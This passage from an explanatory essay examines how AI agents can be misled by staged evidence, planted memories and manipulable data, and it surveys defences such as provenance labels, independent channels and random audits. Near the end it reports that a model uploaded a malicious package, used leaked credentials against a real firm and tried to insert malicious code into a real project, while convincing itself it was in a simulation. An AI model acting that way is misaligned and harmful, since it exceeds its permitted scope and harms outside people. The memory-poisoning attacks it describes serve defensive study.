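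Most of the effect came from the first false passage, so an attacker did not need to control most of what the agent read. False passages written like neutral news reports led to errors 55% of the time, compared with 42% for formal, heavily referenced ones and 37% for rumours. Agents also rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were phrased cautiously, but only 6.8% when they were phrased confidently. Cautious phrasing did not significantly help agents spot false claims.

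The other series wasted the agents' time instead of changing their beliefs. The researchers inserted fake papers into a real network of citations so that an agent following references would go in a loop. GPT-4o entered the trap in 95% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Llama-3-70B did so in only 6%, but mainly because it rarely followed references. Zhan and colleagues found that resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to loops.

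Such an attack counts as staging or not depending on how the fabrications reach the agent. Publishing false pages where an agent will search resembles planting bags in the bin, while altering search results before they reach the agent resembles taping a photograph over the camera. POTEMKIN alters the results, although the agent would see the same text either way. The experiments concern beliefs about facts and citations, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

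### What companies already do

Outside the laboratory, companies have begun trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft reviewed links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

The companies hid instructions behind their summary buttons, and the most aggressive of these inserted entire sales pitches into the assistant's memory. Ready-made tools for creating the buttons are freely available, and their makers advertise them as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

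Microsoft gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. An attempt could also succeed only if someone clicked the button. The 50 attempts are therefore good evidence that ordinary businesses want to influence what assistants remember, but they do not show how many assistants now have a planted recommendation in memory.

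All of these attempts used instructions. Companies may also stage evidence, but Microsoft's search could not have revealed it. Investigators can search for the words in a link that tells an assistant to remember a company, but a flattering, ordinary-looking comment or an empty coffee bag contains no such words.

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts these attacks by whether they target an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the behaviour of many agents together, or the human who supervises them. Hidden instructions in a web page mostly target perception.

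In this scheme, staging most resembles the traps for reasoning, which distort an agent's conclusions without giving it commands, but it has no category of its own. The light-roast enthusiast's extra bags also resemble what Franklin and colleagues call a Sybil attack, in which someone invents several identities to gain more influence over a group decision. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper describes the traps for groups of agents and for human supervisors as more theoretical.

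One experiment the paper cites shows that surroundings can affect what an agent buys even without instructions. Ben-Zion and colleagues had shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries on a budget, and the agents chose less nutritious food. Someone who wanted to influence an agent's purchases might therefore not need to change its beliefs about the customer.

### The missing test

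The most direct test would be to arrange a room, a bin or a set of files so that a system such as RLSP inferred the wrong preference. We know of no such experiment on RLSP or Deep RLSP, though one may exist.

Part of the result for RLSP is predictable without an experiment, because the algorithm assumes that the scene results from Alice's actions alone. If a stranger put two apples in the basket and left the orchard exactly as Alice would have left it, RLSP would infer that Alice wanted apples picked, and its robot would pick more.

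Shah and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which RLSP misses a preference because people did not create the state that satisfies it. For example, the atmosphere suits people despite what they do to it, so RLSP would not learn that they want it that way.

It is much harder to predict how agents that use language models will behave, because such an agent might consider who could have put the bags there. The closest evidence is the accidental case of the user model that treated a scammer's email as a sign of its owner's interest. An experimenter could test this by giving a coffee agent the same photographs of a bin under two conditions. In one, the agent would be told that only staff could reach the bin, and in the other, that a supplier's driver visited every Thursday evening. If it placed the same order in both, it would be behaving like a naive learner.

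## How much weight should a system give to evidence that may have been arranged?

The naive coffee agent ignores the possibility that the driver filled the bin. To correct its calculation, it has to include that possibility and assign it a probability. Suppose it assumes a 50% chance that the supplier arranged the bin, whichever roast the staff prefer. As before, an untouched bin is dark-heavy in 80% of weeks if the staff prefer dark roast and in 20% if they prefer light. A bin arranged by the supplier is always dark-heavy.

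### One bin, ten bins and a bin that points the other way

One dark-heavy bin now has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, the same as when the driver filled the bin in a random half of all weeks. An agent that starts at even odds therefore reaches a probability of 0.6 instead of the naive 0.8.

What ten dark-heavy bins in a row mean depends on how the supplier behaves from week to week. If it tossed a coin every Thursday, each bin would multiply the odds by 1.5, and ten would bring the probability to 98%. But a supplier with a driver on a regular round is more likely to plant bags every week or never. For a persistent stager of this kind, the calculation is:

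P(ten dark-heavy bins | staff prefer dark) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.554

P(ten dark-heavy bins | staff prefer light) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.500

The likelihood ratio is now about 1.11 and the probability that the staff prefer dark roast is about 53%, so the agent is less confident after ten favourable bins than it was after one. Even an office that prefers dark roast would produce ten dark-heavy weeks in a row only 11% of the time, while a persistent stager always would. The run therefore raises the probability of staging from 50% to 95%, and staged bins carry no information about the staff. The agent's confidence in dark roast peaks at 61% after the second bin and then declines.

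In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime. They point out that people often assume in good faith that observations are independent, and rarely ask whether the whole process has failed. When the analysis allows for such a failure, evidence that looks stronger can make a conclusion less certain.

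A light-heavy bin goes against the supplier's interest, so the supplier would not have arranged it:

P(light-heavy | staff prefer dark) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

P(light-heavy | staff prefer light) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of light roast, the same as it would be if nobody ever staged anything, because the chance of staging halves both probabilities.

For any chance of staging s, the likelihood ratio after n dark-heavy bins from a persistent stager is:

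(s + (1 − s) × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.2ⁿ)

The table shows the resulting probability that the staff prefer dark roast, starting from even odds.

| Assumed chance of staging | After one dark-heavy bin | After ten dark-heavy bins | After one light-heavy bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | over 0.999 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

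A 1% chance of staging hardly changes what an agent should conclude from a single bin. But after ten bins, an agent that allows for that chance assigns an 8% probability that the staff prefer light roast, while the naive agent assigns about one in a million.

### What the agent assumes about the stager

These results also assume that the supplier is equally likely to stage in both kinds of office, but a supplier that knows the staff already prefer dark roast may not bother. Suppose it never stages in those offices and has a 50% chance of staging in offices that prefer light roast. One dark-heavy bin then raises the probability of dark roast to 57%, but ten in a row lower it to 18%. A run of ten is evidence for light roast because it is unlikely without staging, and this supplier stages only in offices that prefer light roast.

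A supplier that understood the agent's reasoning could also exploit it by leaving the bin alone for one week in ten. If that week's bin was light-heavy and the other nine were dark-heavy, an agent that expects stagers to fill the bin every week would conclude that nobody had staged anything. It would then give all ten bins full weight and put the odds at 65,536 to 1 in favour of dark roast.

It is safer to assume that a stager imitates an office that really does prefer dark roast, including its occasional light-heavy weeks. The two kinds of dark-looking record are then indistinguishable, which puts a limit on what any record can do for the supplier:

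likelihood ratio in favour of dark roast ≤ 1/s

With a 50% chance of staging, no number of bins can raise the agent's confidence from even odds to more than 67%. With a 10% chance, the limit is 91%. But a light-heavy bin now also counts for less, because the supplier might have left it there for realism. With a 50% chance of staging, its likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. Evidence against the stager's interest deserves full weight only if the stager would not have used it to make the rest more convincing.

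### More weight brings more planting

The chance of staging also depends on how much weight the agent gives to the bags in the bin. The supplier plants bags because the agent counts them, and would plant more if each bag counted for more. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to data when that weight changes the data. Their examples include search engines that rank websites and shops that rely on customer reviews.

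Suppose one agent buys for many offices, each with its own dark-roast supplier. For each office, let η be the staff's real taste for dark roast and x the taste that the bin suggests. The agent places an order according to a simple rule:

order = β × x + constant

The weight β sets how strongly the order responds to the bin. A supplier that plants b units of false evidence gains β × b in orders and pays b²/(2mγ), so each extra bag is harder to plant than the last. Here γ is the supplier's own skill at staging, or its willingness, and m is how easy this kind of evidence is for anyone to fake. The supplier keeps planting until the next bag would cost as much as it earned, which gives:

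x = η + mβγ

If every supplier had the same γ, the agent could subtract the planted amount and recover η exactly. When suppliers differ, the agent cannot tell whether a full bin comes from an office that loves dark roast or from a supplier that is good at filling bins.

In the simplest case, η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m = 1. The constant in the rule takes care of the averages. If η and γ now stand for differences from those averages, each order misses the staff's real taste by β²γ − (1 − β)η, and the mean squared error is:

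(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term comes from responding too little to real tastes and the second from responding to planted bags.

| Weight on the bin | Error from ignoring real tastes | Error from planted bags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the bin) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best committed weight) | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (equilibrium) | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

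A weight of 1 would be right if nobody planted evidence, but once suppliers respond to that weight by planting some, the agent does no better than if it had never looked at the bin.

A designer who noticed the errors might collect new data and estimate the weight again. After suppliers have adapted to a weight of β, the estimate that best fits the data is 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the designer would move to 0.5. Suppliers would then plant less, the bins would look more reliable, and the next estimate would be 0.8. The next two estimates would be about 0.61 and 0.73, and they would eventually settle at about 0.68. This is the equilibrium, where the weight is the best response to the planting it causes.

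Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer can do better by committing to a weight below the equilibrium one. At equilibrium, the agent is making the best use of its evidence, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also reduces planting and makes the evidence more accurate, and this gain is larger than the harm. In this case the best weight is 0.59. The designer has to keep it there even though, once suppliers adapt, their data would justify a weight of 0.74.

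Most of the improvement comes from taking manipulation into account, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.318. Commitment cuts it by a further 9%. Frankel and Kartik show that when taste and staging skill are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the equilibrium weight, however easy the evidence is to fake.

Commitment can help far more if the suppliers of disliked coffee are the best at staging. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for online shops, where sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In extreme cases, the equilibrium is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is nearly perfect. The best weight may then even be above 1, because if the worst suppliers do the most planting, bins in different offices look more alike than the staff's tastes are, and the agent has to magnify the differences that remain. The best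 weight is still below the equilibrium weight.

The model covers only rules in which the order rises linearly with the evidence. It also assumes that the agent has no interest in staging skill for its own sake. A college might reasonably want students who are good at preparing for tests, and Frankel and Kartik show that the advice reverses when this interest is strong enough. A coffee agent has no reason to reward a supplier for its skill at filling bins. When a system has several kinds of evidence, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the kind that is easiest to manipulate. For credit scores, this could mean relying more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of the credit limit is in use.

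### Paying less than the fake costs

In Frankel and Kartik's model, suppliers plant something whenever the weight is above zero, because the first few bags cost almost nothing. If even the first bag costs a substantial amount, the agent can prevent all planting. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a related problem in insurance. One party has a secure income. The other dislikes risk and has an uncertain income that both can see but that the second party can falsify at a cost.

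Suppose a farmer shares the risk of a harvest with an investor and can hide part of the crop at a cost of 30 cents for every euro hidden. If the farmer owed the investor 50 cents of each extra euro harvested, hiding a euro would save 20 cents. If the farmer owed 30 cents or less, hiding it would save nothing. For a broad class of falsification costs, Lacker and Weinberg find that under the best contract that prevents falsification, the payment is the same across low incomes and, above a certain point, changes by less than one unit for each extra unit of income.

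In the same way, if planting a bag costs the supplier 30 cents, the agent could make sure that each extra bag in the bin earns the supplier no more than 30 cents in profit. Nobody would then plant any, and the bin would be accurate. But the order would respond only weakly to what the staff drink. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract sometimes allows some falsification, because preventing all of it would give up too much of the contract's benefit. They also identify conditions under which preventing all of it is best.

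### Better measurement can stop the learning

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) shows why measuring more precisely can fail to remove these trade-offs when the observer keeps watching the same party over time. In the paper's model, an investor funds a startup without knowing whether it is worth funding, but the startup knows. The investor sees a continuous stream of noisy performance reports and gets occasional chances to withdraw. A good startup performs well without special effort, while a poor one can match it only by paying for a hidden boost.

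A poor startup that cares enough about the future inflates its results when its reputation is middling. It has little to gain from inflating them when its reputation is good, and it gives up when its reputation is very bad because it expects to lose its funding anyway. In one numerical example, it starts inflating when the investor sees a 20% chance that it is poor, inflates most at 57%, where the investor would first choose to withdraw, and stops at 63%. Reports may therefore improve just as the investor is losing confidence, which Ekmekci and colleagues suggest may help explain why some startups reported impressive growth shortly before investors pulled out.

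Suppose the reports become much less noisy. If the poor startup carried on as before, a few reports would expose it, so it has to imitate a good one almost perfectly. The investor expects this and learns little from good reports. When chances to withdraw come often, only moderately noisy reports are useful, because the investor's payoff approaches what it would have been with no reports both when the noise is overwhelming and when it almost disappears.

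Slower decisions can help. When chances to withdraw are rare enough, the poor startup has less reason to inflate its reports aggressively, so clearer reports reveal that it is poor. But if both sides become extremely patient, the investor learns nothing useful, because it cannot promise not to use future reports against the startup, and the startup therefore never stops pretending.

A live count of every bag in the office might therefore be no more informative than a weekly photograph. It would show the agent more, but a supplier with a contract at stake would stage more thoroughly. Reviewing the contract every quarter instead of every Friday might reduce the staging, although staff would wait longer for a mistake to end. The model assumes that imitation is possible at a fixed cost. Greater precision would still improve a measurement that the supplier could not imitate, such as what biologists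 call an index.

### Where to put the threshold

Many systems have to give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to approve a loan. Computer scientists who study *strategic classification* ask how to choose a rule for such decisions when people change their data in response to it. In the standard model, a rule f gives each case +1 or −1, and a person whose true data are x presents whatever data x′ maximize:

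f(x′) − λ × (cost of changing x to x′)

The number λ sets how much the cost matters. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their data whenever λ times the cost is less than 2.

Suppose the agent ought to switch an office to dark roast if at least 60% of its coffee is dark, and each supplier can afford to raise the apparent share by up to 10 points. If the agent required an apparent share of 60%, every office with a true share of 50% or more would pass. If it required 70% instead, an office at 62% would pass with its supplier's help, but one at 58% could not. The agent would then make no mistakes, provided that every supplier stages whenever doing so would bring its office up to the threshold.

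In this kind of model, staging does no harm when the supplier deserves the order. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation hurts the learner only when the right answer is no. At the higher threshold, the agent even relies on suppliers of popular coffee to stage evidence.

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) summarises the 2016 work that introduced the formal model. In that work's tests on real data, a classifier designed to account for manipulation did better than a standard one when people gamed it, but overall accuracy still fell as gaming increased.

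The higher threshold also fails if suppliers don't behave as the agent expects. An office at 65% with an honest supplier should get dark roast but falls short of 70%. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this *over-defence*. In *under-defence*, people manipulate more than the designers expected. For example, a nervous supplier might plant 20 points' worth of bags for an office at 55%. The paper attributes both errors to the assumption that manipulators weigh costs and benefits correctly. It argues that real people fear losses more than they value gains, judge their own position only roughly, and overestimate small chances.

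The experiments tested classifiers on six datasets, including credit and census records. A classifier built for perfectly rational manipulators lost about 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated manipulators had these biases. On the census data, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.4%. A classifier that allowed for the biases reached 81.5%, but against rational manipulators it scored 75.3%, somewhat worse than the first classifier.

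The manipulators in these tests were simulated, and their biases came from the same psychological theory that the new classifier uses, so the comparison favours it. The results are stronger evidence of how much harm a wrong guess about manipulators can do than of the new classifier's advantage. The method also needs examples of data before and after manipulation to estimate people's biases, and an agent that sees the bin only on Fridays has no record of how the bin looked before the driver came. If the stager is an AI agent, it may behave more like the rational manipulator in the older models.

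### Keeping to a low weight

Commitment is difficult because the agent can always see a better use for its data. In the worked case, suppliers that have adapted to a weight of 0.59 leave bins that would justify 0.74. If the agent switched to 0.74 before they noticed, its error would fall from 0.289 to 0.258. That one-time gain of 0.031 is slightly larger than commitment's 0.028 advantage over the equilibrium. But suppliers would respond by planting more, and the agent would lose the advantage.

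A designer can write a fixed weight into a program, which makes commitment easier for software than for a human buyer. But many learning systems retrain on recent data, and a system that did so automatically would drift back to the equilibrium without anyone deciding to break the commitment. The designer would have to exclude this weight from the retraining and explain to customers why the agent ignores useful information.

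Frankel and Kartik observe that when many banks use the same credit information, any bank that deliberately underuses it puts itself at a disadvantage and does little to reduce manipulation, since borrowers are trying to impress all the banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore read the equilibrium as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and the lower weight as a possible aim for government intervention. A company whose agent buys most of the coffee in a city could benefit from underusing evidence, but a company with a small share of the market probably could not.

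### Guessing the chance of staging

Nobody can tell the agent that the chance of staging is 50%. For a single decision, though, it may only need to know whether the chance is above or below some level. Suppose 30% of offices prefer dark roast, and both kinds of wrong order are equally bad. An agent that follows the bin gets this share of orders right:

0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2s) + 0.7 × 0.8 × (1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.5s

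An agent that always orders light roast is right 70% of the time. Following the bin is better if the chance of staging is below 20%, so the agent only needs to know whether the chance is below that threshold. At a 50% chance, following the bin would give the right order only 55% of the time.

The agent's own policy may raise the chance above that threshold. If it trusts the bin because only 15% of suppliers stage, the others have a reason to start. The cost of staging can also change. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, criticise earlier work for treating the cost of manipulation as fixed, when today's decisions affect what manipulation will cost tomorrow. A supplier that has once arranged for a driver to stop at the bin can do it again more cheaply. They choose a rule that holds up across a range of possible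 costs, and let that range depend on the rule. They find that accounting for this dependence reduces uncertainty about costs and curbs gaming better over time.

An agent can also use the bins to estimate the chance of staging, as it did when ten dark-heavy weeks raised its estimate to 95%. But that estimate relied on an assumption about how stagers behave. If stagers perfectly copy the habits of dark-roast offices, the agent cannot use the bins to tell the two apart and needs other evidence, such as an audit.

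### Who pays for distrust

An agent that discounts honest people's evidence serves them worse on average. Suppose again that 30% of offices prefer dark roast and that nobody stages anything, but that the agent assumes a 50% chance of staging. A dark-heavy bin then raises the agent's probability that the office prefers dark roast only from 30% to 39%, so the agent always orders light. It is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. The loss is much larger for offices that prefer dark roast, which would have received it in 80% of weeks and now never do. Offices that prefer light roast are better off, because the agent no longer misreads their occasional dark-heavy weeks.

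Distrusting evidence therefore most hurts people with unusual tastes, who depend on it to move the agent away from its starting assumption. The same is true in Frankel and Kartik's model. At a weight of 0.59, an office whose taste is one unit above average gets an order only 0.59 units above average if its supplier does only the typical amount of planting. The agent discounts evidence from honest offices too, because it cannot tell which ones they are.

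Frankel and Kartik judge a rule only by its average accuracy, which leaves out this unfairness and the effort spent on staging. They note that a government would choose an even lower weight if it also cared about the effort citizens waste on gaming. A designer who cared most about unusual offices might choose a higher weight.

### Suspicion that evidence cannot correct

An agent may also keep suspecting that its environment is staged when the evidence suggests it is real. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents describes how one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, treated a real environment as an artificial one. Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise against a fictional firm and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen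 outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database.

In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. During the incident, it clearly judged only about 1% of the outputs of its actions to be signs of a real system. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. When Anthropic showed each of these outputs separately to other copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. When the model came across real internet domains, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate, and when real security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors.

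A sufficiently elaborate simulation could produce anything the model might see, so a model can mistakenly count every observation as evidence of one. A coffee agent would make this mistake if it took dark-heavy bins as proof of staging and light-heavy bins as proof of very subtle staging. Under Bayes' rule, if one kind of bin makes staging more likely, the other has to make it less likely.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar reasoning in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report that the model often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so the researchers regard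 it as no evidence either way. They also compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from several models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Excess suspicion may be only part of the explanation, since the conclusion was also convenient for a model trying to finish its task. Anthropic edited the record of the incident, adding signs that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. The share of responses acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. It gave up its original route to the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 would continue its attack in situations where, if asked separately,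 it said this would harm a real person. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

In the coffee office, an agent that finds light roast easier to order would have a similar reason to call every bin with mostly dark roast staged. Its designers could check for this bias as Anthropic did, by showing each photograph to a fresh copy of the agent that has no order to place and comparing the two readings.

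## What protects a system besides weighing the evidence better?

If a careful stager may have filled the bins, counting more bins can raise the coffee agent's confidence only up to a limit. Beyond that, the agent needs other facts, such as who threw the bags away. Its designers can also reduce what a stager can gain, or limit the harm a false conclusion can do.

### Recording where evidence comes from

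The agent could store each piece of evidence with a record of its origin, or *provenance*. For a photograph of the bin, the record has to cover which camera took it, who could have put bags in the bin, and whose taste the bags are supposed to reflect. Identifying the source alone is not enough. In the attack that Bu and colleagues tested, the posts misled the memory systems even though they named their publishers correctly.

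Provenance can also disappear when an agent condenses its notes. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow, which the agent may then store as the user's own. A later task then seems to have the user's support. They propose that the platform keep the record of origin, where the language model cannot rewrite it, and that a claim in memory have no more authority than the least trusted source behind it. The rule also covers trusted tools that read outside material, so a photograph from the office's own camera would deserve no more trust than the least trusted person who can reach the bin.

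*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each memory and records which earlier memories it came from. It addresses attacks in which someone plants separate pieces of content and waits for the agent to combine them into a note of its own. A signature can show who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can still sign a misleading delivery record.

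A model may not act on the labels it is shown. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six models as back-office assistants over simulated series of 60 sessions. Outside documents contained 150 false items per model, such as a new bank account for a supplier. In one condition, the models saw whether each memory was trusted. In another, the surrounding software also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not lead to a payment or data transfer unless the user confirmed it. The table shows how often a false item later caused a wrong action.

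| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Whenever a model saw a trusted and an untrusted memory together and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The failures occurred when no trusted memory was available, as with a coffee agent that has only the bin as evidence. The false items were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so Motwani treats the first two columns as minimum rates.

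Even when nobody attacked, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the models completed correctly without involving the user to 86%, from between 89% and 100%. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. Labels without enforcement were more of a nuisance with the cautious models. The software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, which made the merged entry untrusted, so the model asked again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges concerned something the user had already supplied.

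In an office, better attribution also means watching people more closely. A badge lock on the bin would show who opened it, but it would record when each employee took a break. The supplier could respond by persuading an employee to throw the bags away, and the agent would still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate badge record.

### Evidence that no single party controls

Suppose the agent orders dark roast only if the bin, the counter inside the coffee machine and a short staff survey all point to it. Each costs the supplier 1 to fake, each fake has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, and the order is worth 4. If the supplier has to fake n channels, its average profit is:

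4 × 0.8ⁿ − n

| Channels to fake | Cost | Chance that every fake goes unnoticed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 51% | −0.95 |

Staging is no longer profitable with three channels, but this assumes that the supplier has to fake each one separately. If the supplier also leases out the machine and runs the survey, it may be able to fake all three by editing one database, in which case its profit returns to 2.20.

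Requiring all three channels to agree also makes the agent miss some real preferences. If each channel has a 90% chance of reflecting a real taste for dark roast, and their errors are independent, all three will reflect it only about 73% of the time.

The agent usually cannot tell from reports alone whether they have separate origins. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the same set of reports can come from independent evidence or from one source retold many times, and that these two cases can call for different conclusions. A method that reads only the reports therefore cannot always be right.

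Bara also had a language model write reports on invented documents. A method that treated the reports as independent became badly overconfident as the number of reports on a single document rose. The true value lay within its stated range 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32. The problem disappeared when the reports drew on 16 separate sources. Grouping similar reports was a poor substitute for knowing their sources, because the number of groups depended on how the model had written the reports and hardly changed when the number of real sources quadrupled.

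*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge news. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of lies about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Telling it that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Given the same notice, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the lies, but also all the true claims about invented people.

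Showing the model only one report from each group of copies worked better. On real news articles with inserted claims, this reduced the share of lies that phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9%. When the attacker reworded the copies and added invented details, the share was 34%. The method cannot help when outlets agree on a lie without copying one another. A coffee supplier could arrange such an agreement by paying the company that services the machine, so the agent needs sources with different interests as well as different names.

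### Asking people, or changing something

The agent could ask the staff what they like to drink, since the planted bags would not affect their answers. It would learn less by asking the office manager whether the staff prefer dark roast, because she might look at the same bin before replying. Motwani mentions this risk for email, where a user might read a planted value back from the message that contained it.

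Questions take up people's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. While its question waits, an agent can do other work or search existing records, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. If someone may be staging evidence, finding an answer in the records is less reassuring, because that person may have tampered with them too.

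People who answer many requests may stop considering them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gives stronger evidence from 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put less effort into comments, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

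Hurried approval is especially harmful if the agent learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. In Motwani's system, one careless approval makes a planted value count as the user's own statement. With a simulated user who approved half of the bad prompts, Llama 4 Maverick's failure rate under enforcement rose from 5% to 15%. Models that asked an open question did not present a planted value for the user to approve.

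Better approval prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers review actions proposed by an agent, half of which would have broken the user's earlier instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the forbidden actions, compared with 32.5% for those who saw a full log of events. Volunteers whose screen stated the combined consequence and linked it to the evidence approved 24%, although the difference between 24% and 32.5% could be due to chance. That screen took twice as long to use as the conventional prompt, and its users approved 86% of legitimate actions instead of 92%.

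In a useful prompt, the coffee agent might tell the office manager that it was about to sign a year's contract because twelve bags had appeared between Thursday evening and Friday morning. The manager could then connect the bags with the driver's visit.

The agent could also change something and watch how people respond. Suppose it tosses a coin each morning to decide which roast goes into the machine, and weighs the leftover beans each evening. If the staff prefer dark roast, they should drink more on dark-roast days. A driver who poured away beans every Thursday would not bias the comparison, because Thursday is equally likely to be a day for either roast. To fake a preference, the driver would have to find out which roast was chosen each day and then get to the beans. The coin also prevents the agent from choosing days that favour the roast it finds easier to order.

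This method takes longer than asking, and the staff would often get the roast they like less. Such trials may be acceptable for coffee but not for medicine. An employee could still drink less on dark-roast days to influence the agent, but she would have to go without coffee to do it. The experiments by Motwani and by Hossain and colleagues tested questions and prompts, so they do not show how well these trials would work.

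### Random audits with penalties

An audit establishes what happened, perhaps by checking the building's door records and interviewing everyone who uses the kitchen, but it is too expensive to do every week. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem between a firm and an outside investor. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, and proving the figure to the investor costs money. If the contract must fix in advance which results lead to an audit, the best one resembles a loan. When earnings are low, the firm is always audited and pays less. Otherwise, it pays a fixed sum without an audit.

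Townsend then showed that random audits can be better. In his example, a firm has either high or low earnings, and the fixed contract requires an audit after every claim of low earnings. A firm that lied would lose everything, which is more than enough to deter it. Because harsher penalties allow less frequent audits, the investor can audit slightly less often without making a lie worthwhile, and the firm benefits from the saving.

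Suppose that staging a scene costs the supplier 1 and that a successful one is worth 4. If an audit exposes the staging, the supplier gets no order and pays a penalty of 10. When the probability of an audit is p, the supplier's average profit from staging is:

4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1 = 3 − 14p

This is negative when p is above 3/14, or about 21%. An agent that served 50 offices would have to audit 11 of them each week, chosen at random. In general, staging does not pay if:

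probability of an audit > (value of success − cost of staging) ÷ (value of success + penalty)

With a penalty of 100, auditing 3% of scenes would be enough. But if one bin determined the orders for all 50 offices, success would be worth 200, and a penalty of 10 would deter the supplier only if the agent audited about 95% of scenes.

The penalty also depends on identifying the stager. If audits always expose planted bags but trace them to the supplier only half the time, the required audit rate rises from 21% to 33%. If audits never identify the supplier, the required rate is 75%, because the supplier risks only its effort and the order. The companies that Microsoft caught hiding instructions for AI assistants have money and reputations to lose, but an anonymous account on a platform for AI agents may not.

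Penalties could encourage a different kind of staging, where a rival might plant dark-roast bags to get the dark-roast supplier blamed. The auditor therefore has to find out who brought the bags, since the company that would profit from them may be innocent.

Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. If audits missed half of all staged scenes, the office would need twice as many. He also assumes that both sides know the odds of an audit and can rely on them. Once staging stops, each audit looks like a waste of money, but cancelling them would give the supplier a reason to start staging again.

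The simulated attackers in the experiments by Motwani and by Bu and colleagues risked nothing by attacking, so the results do not show how well penalties would deter real companies.

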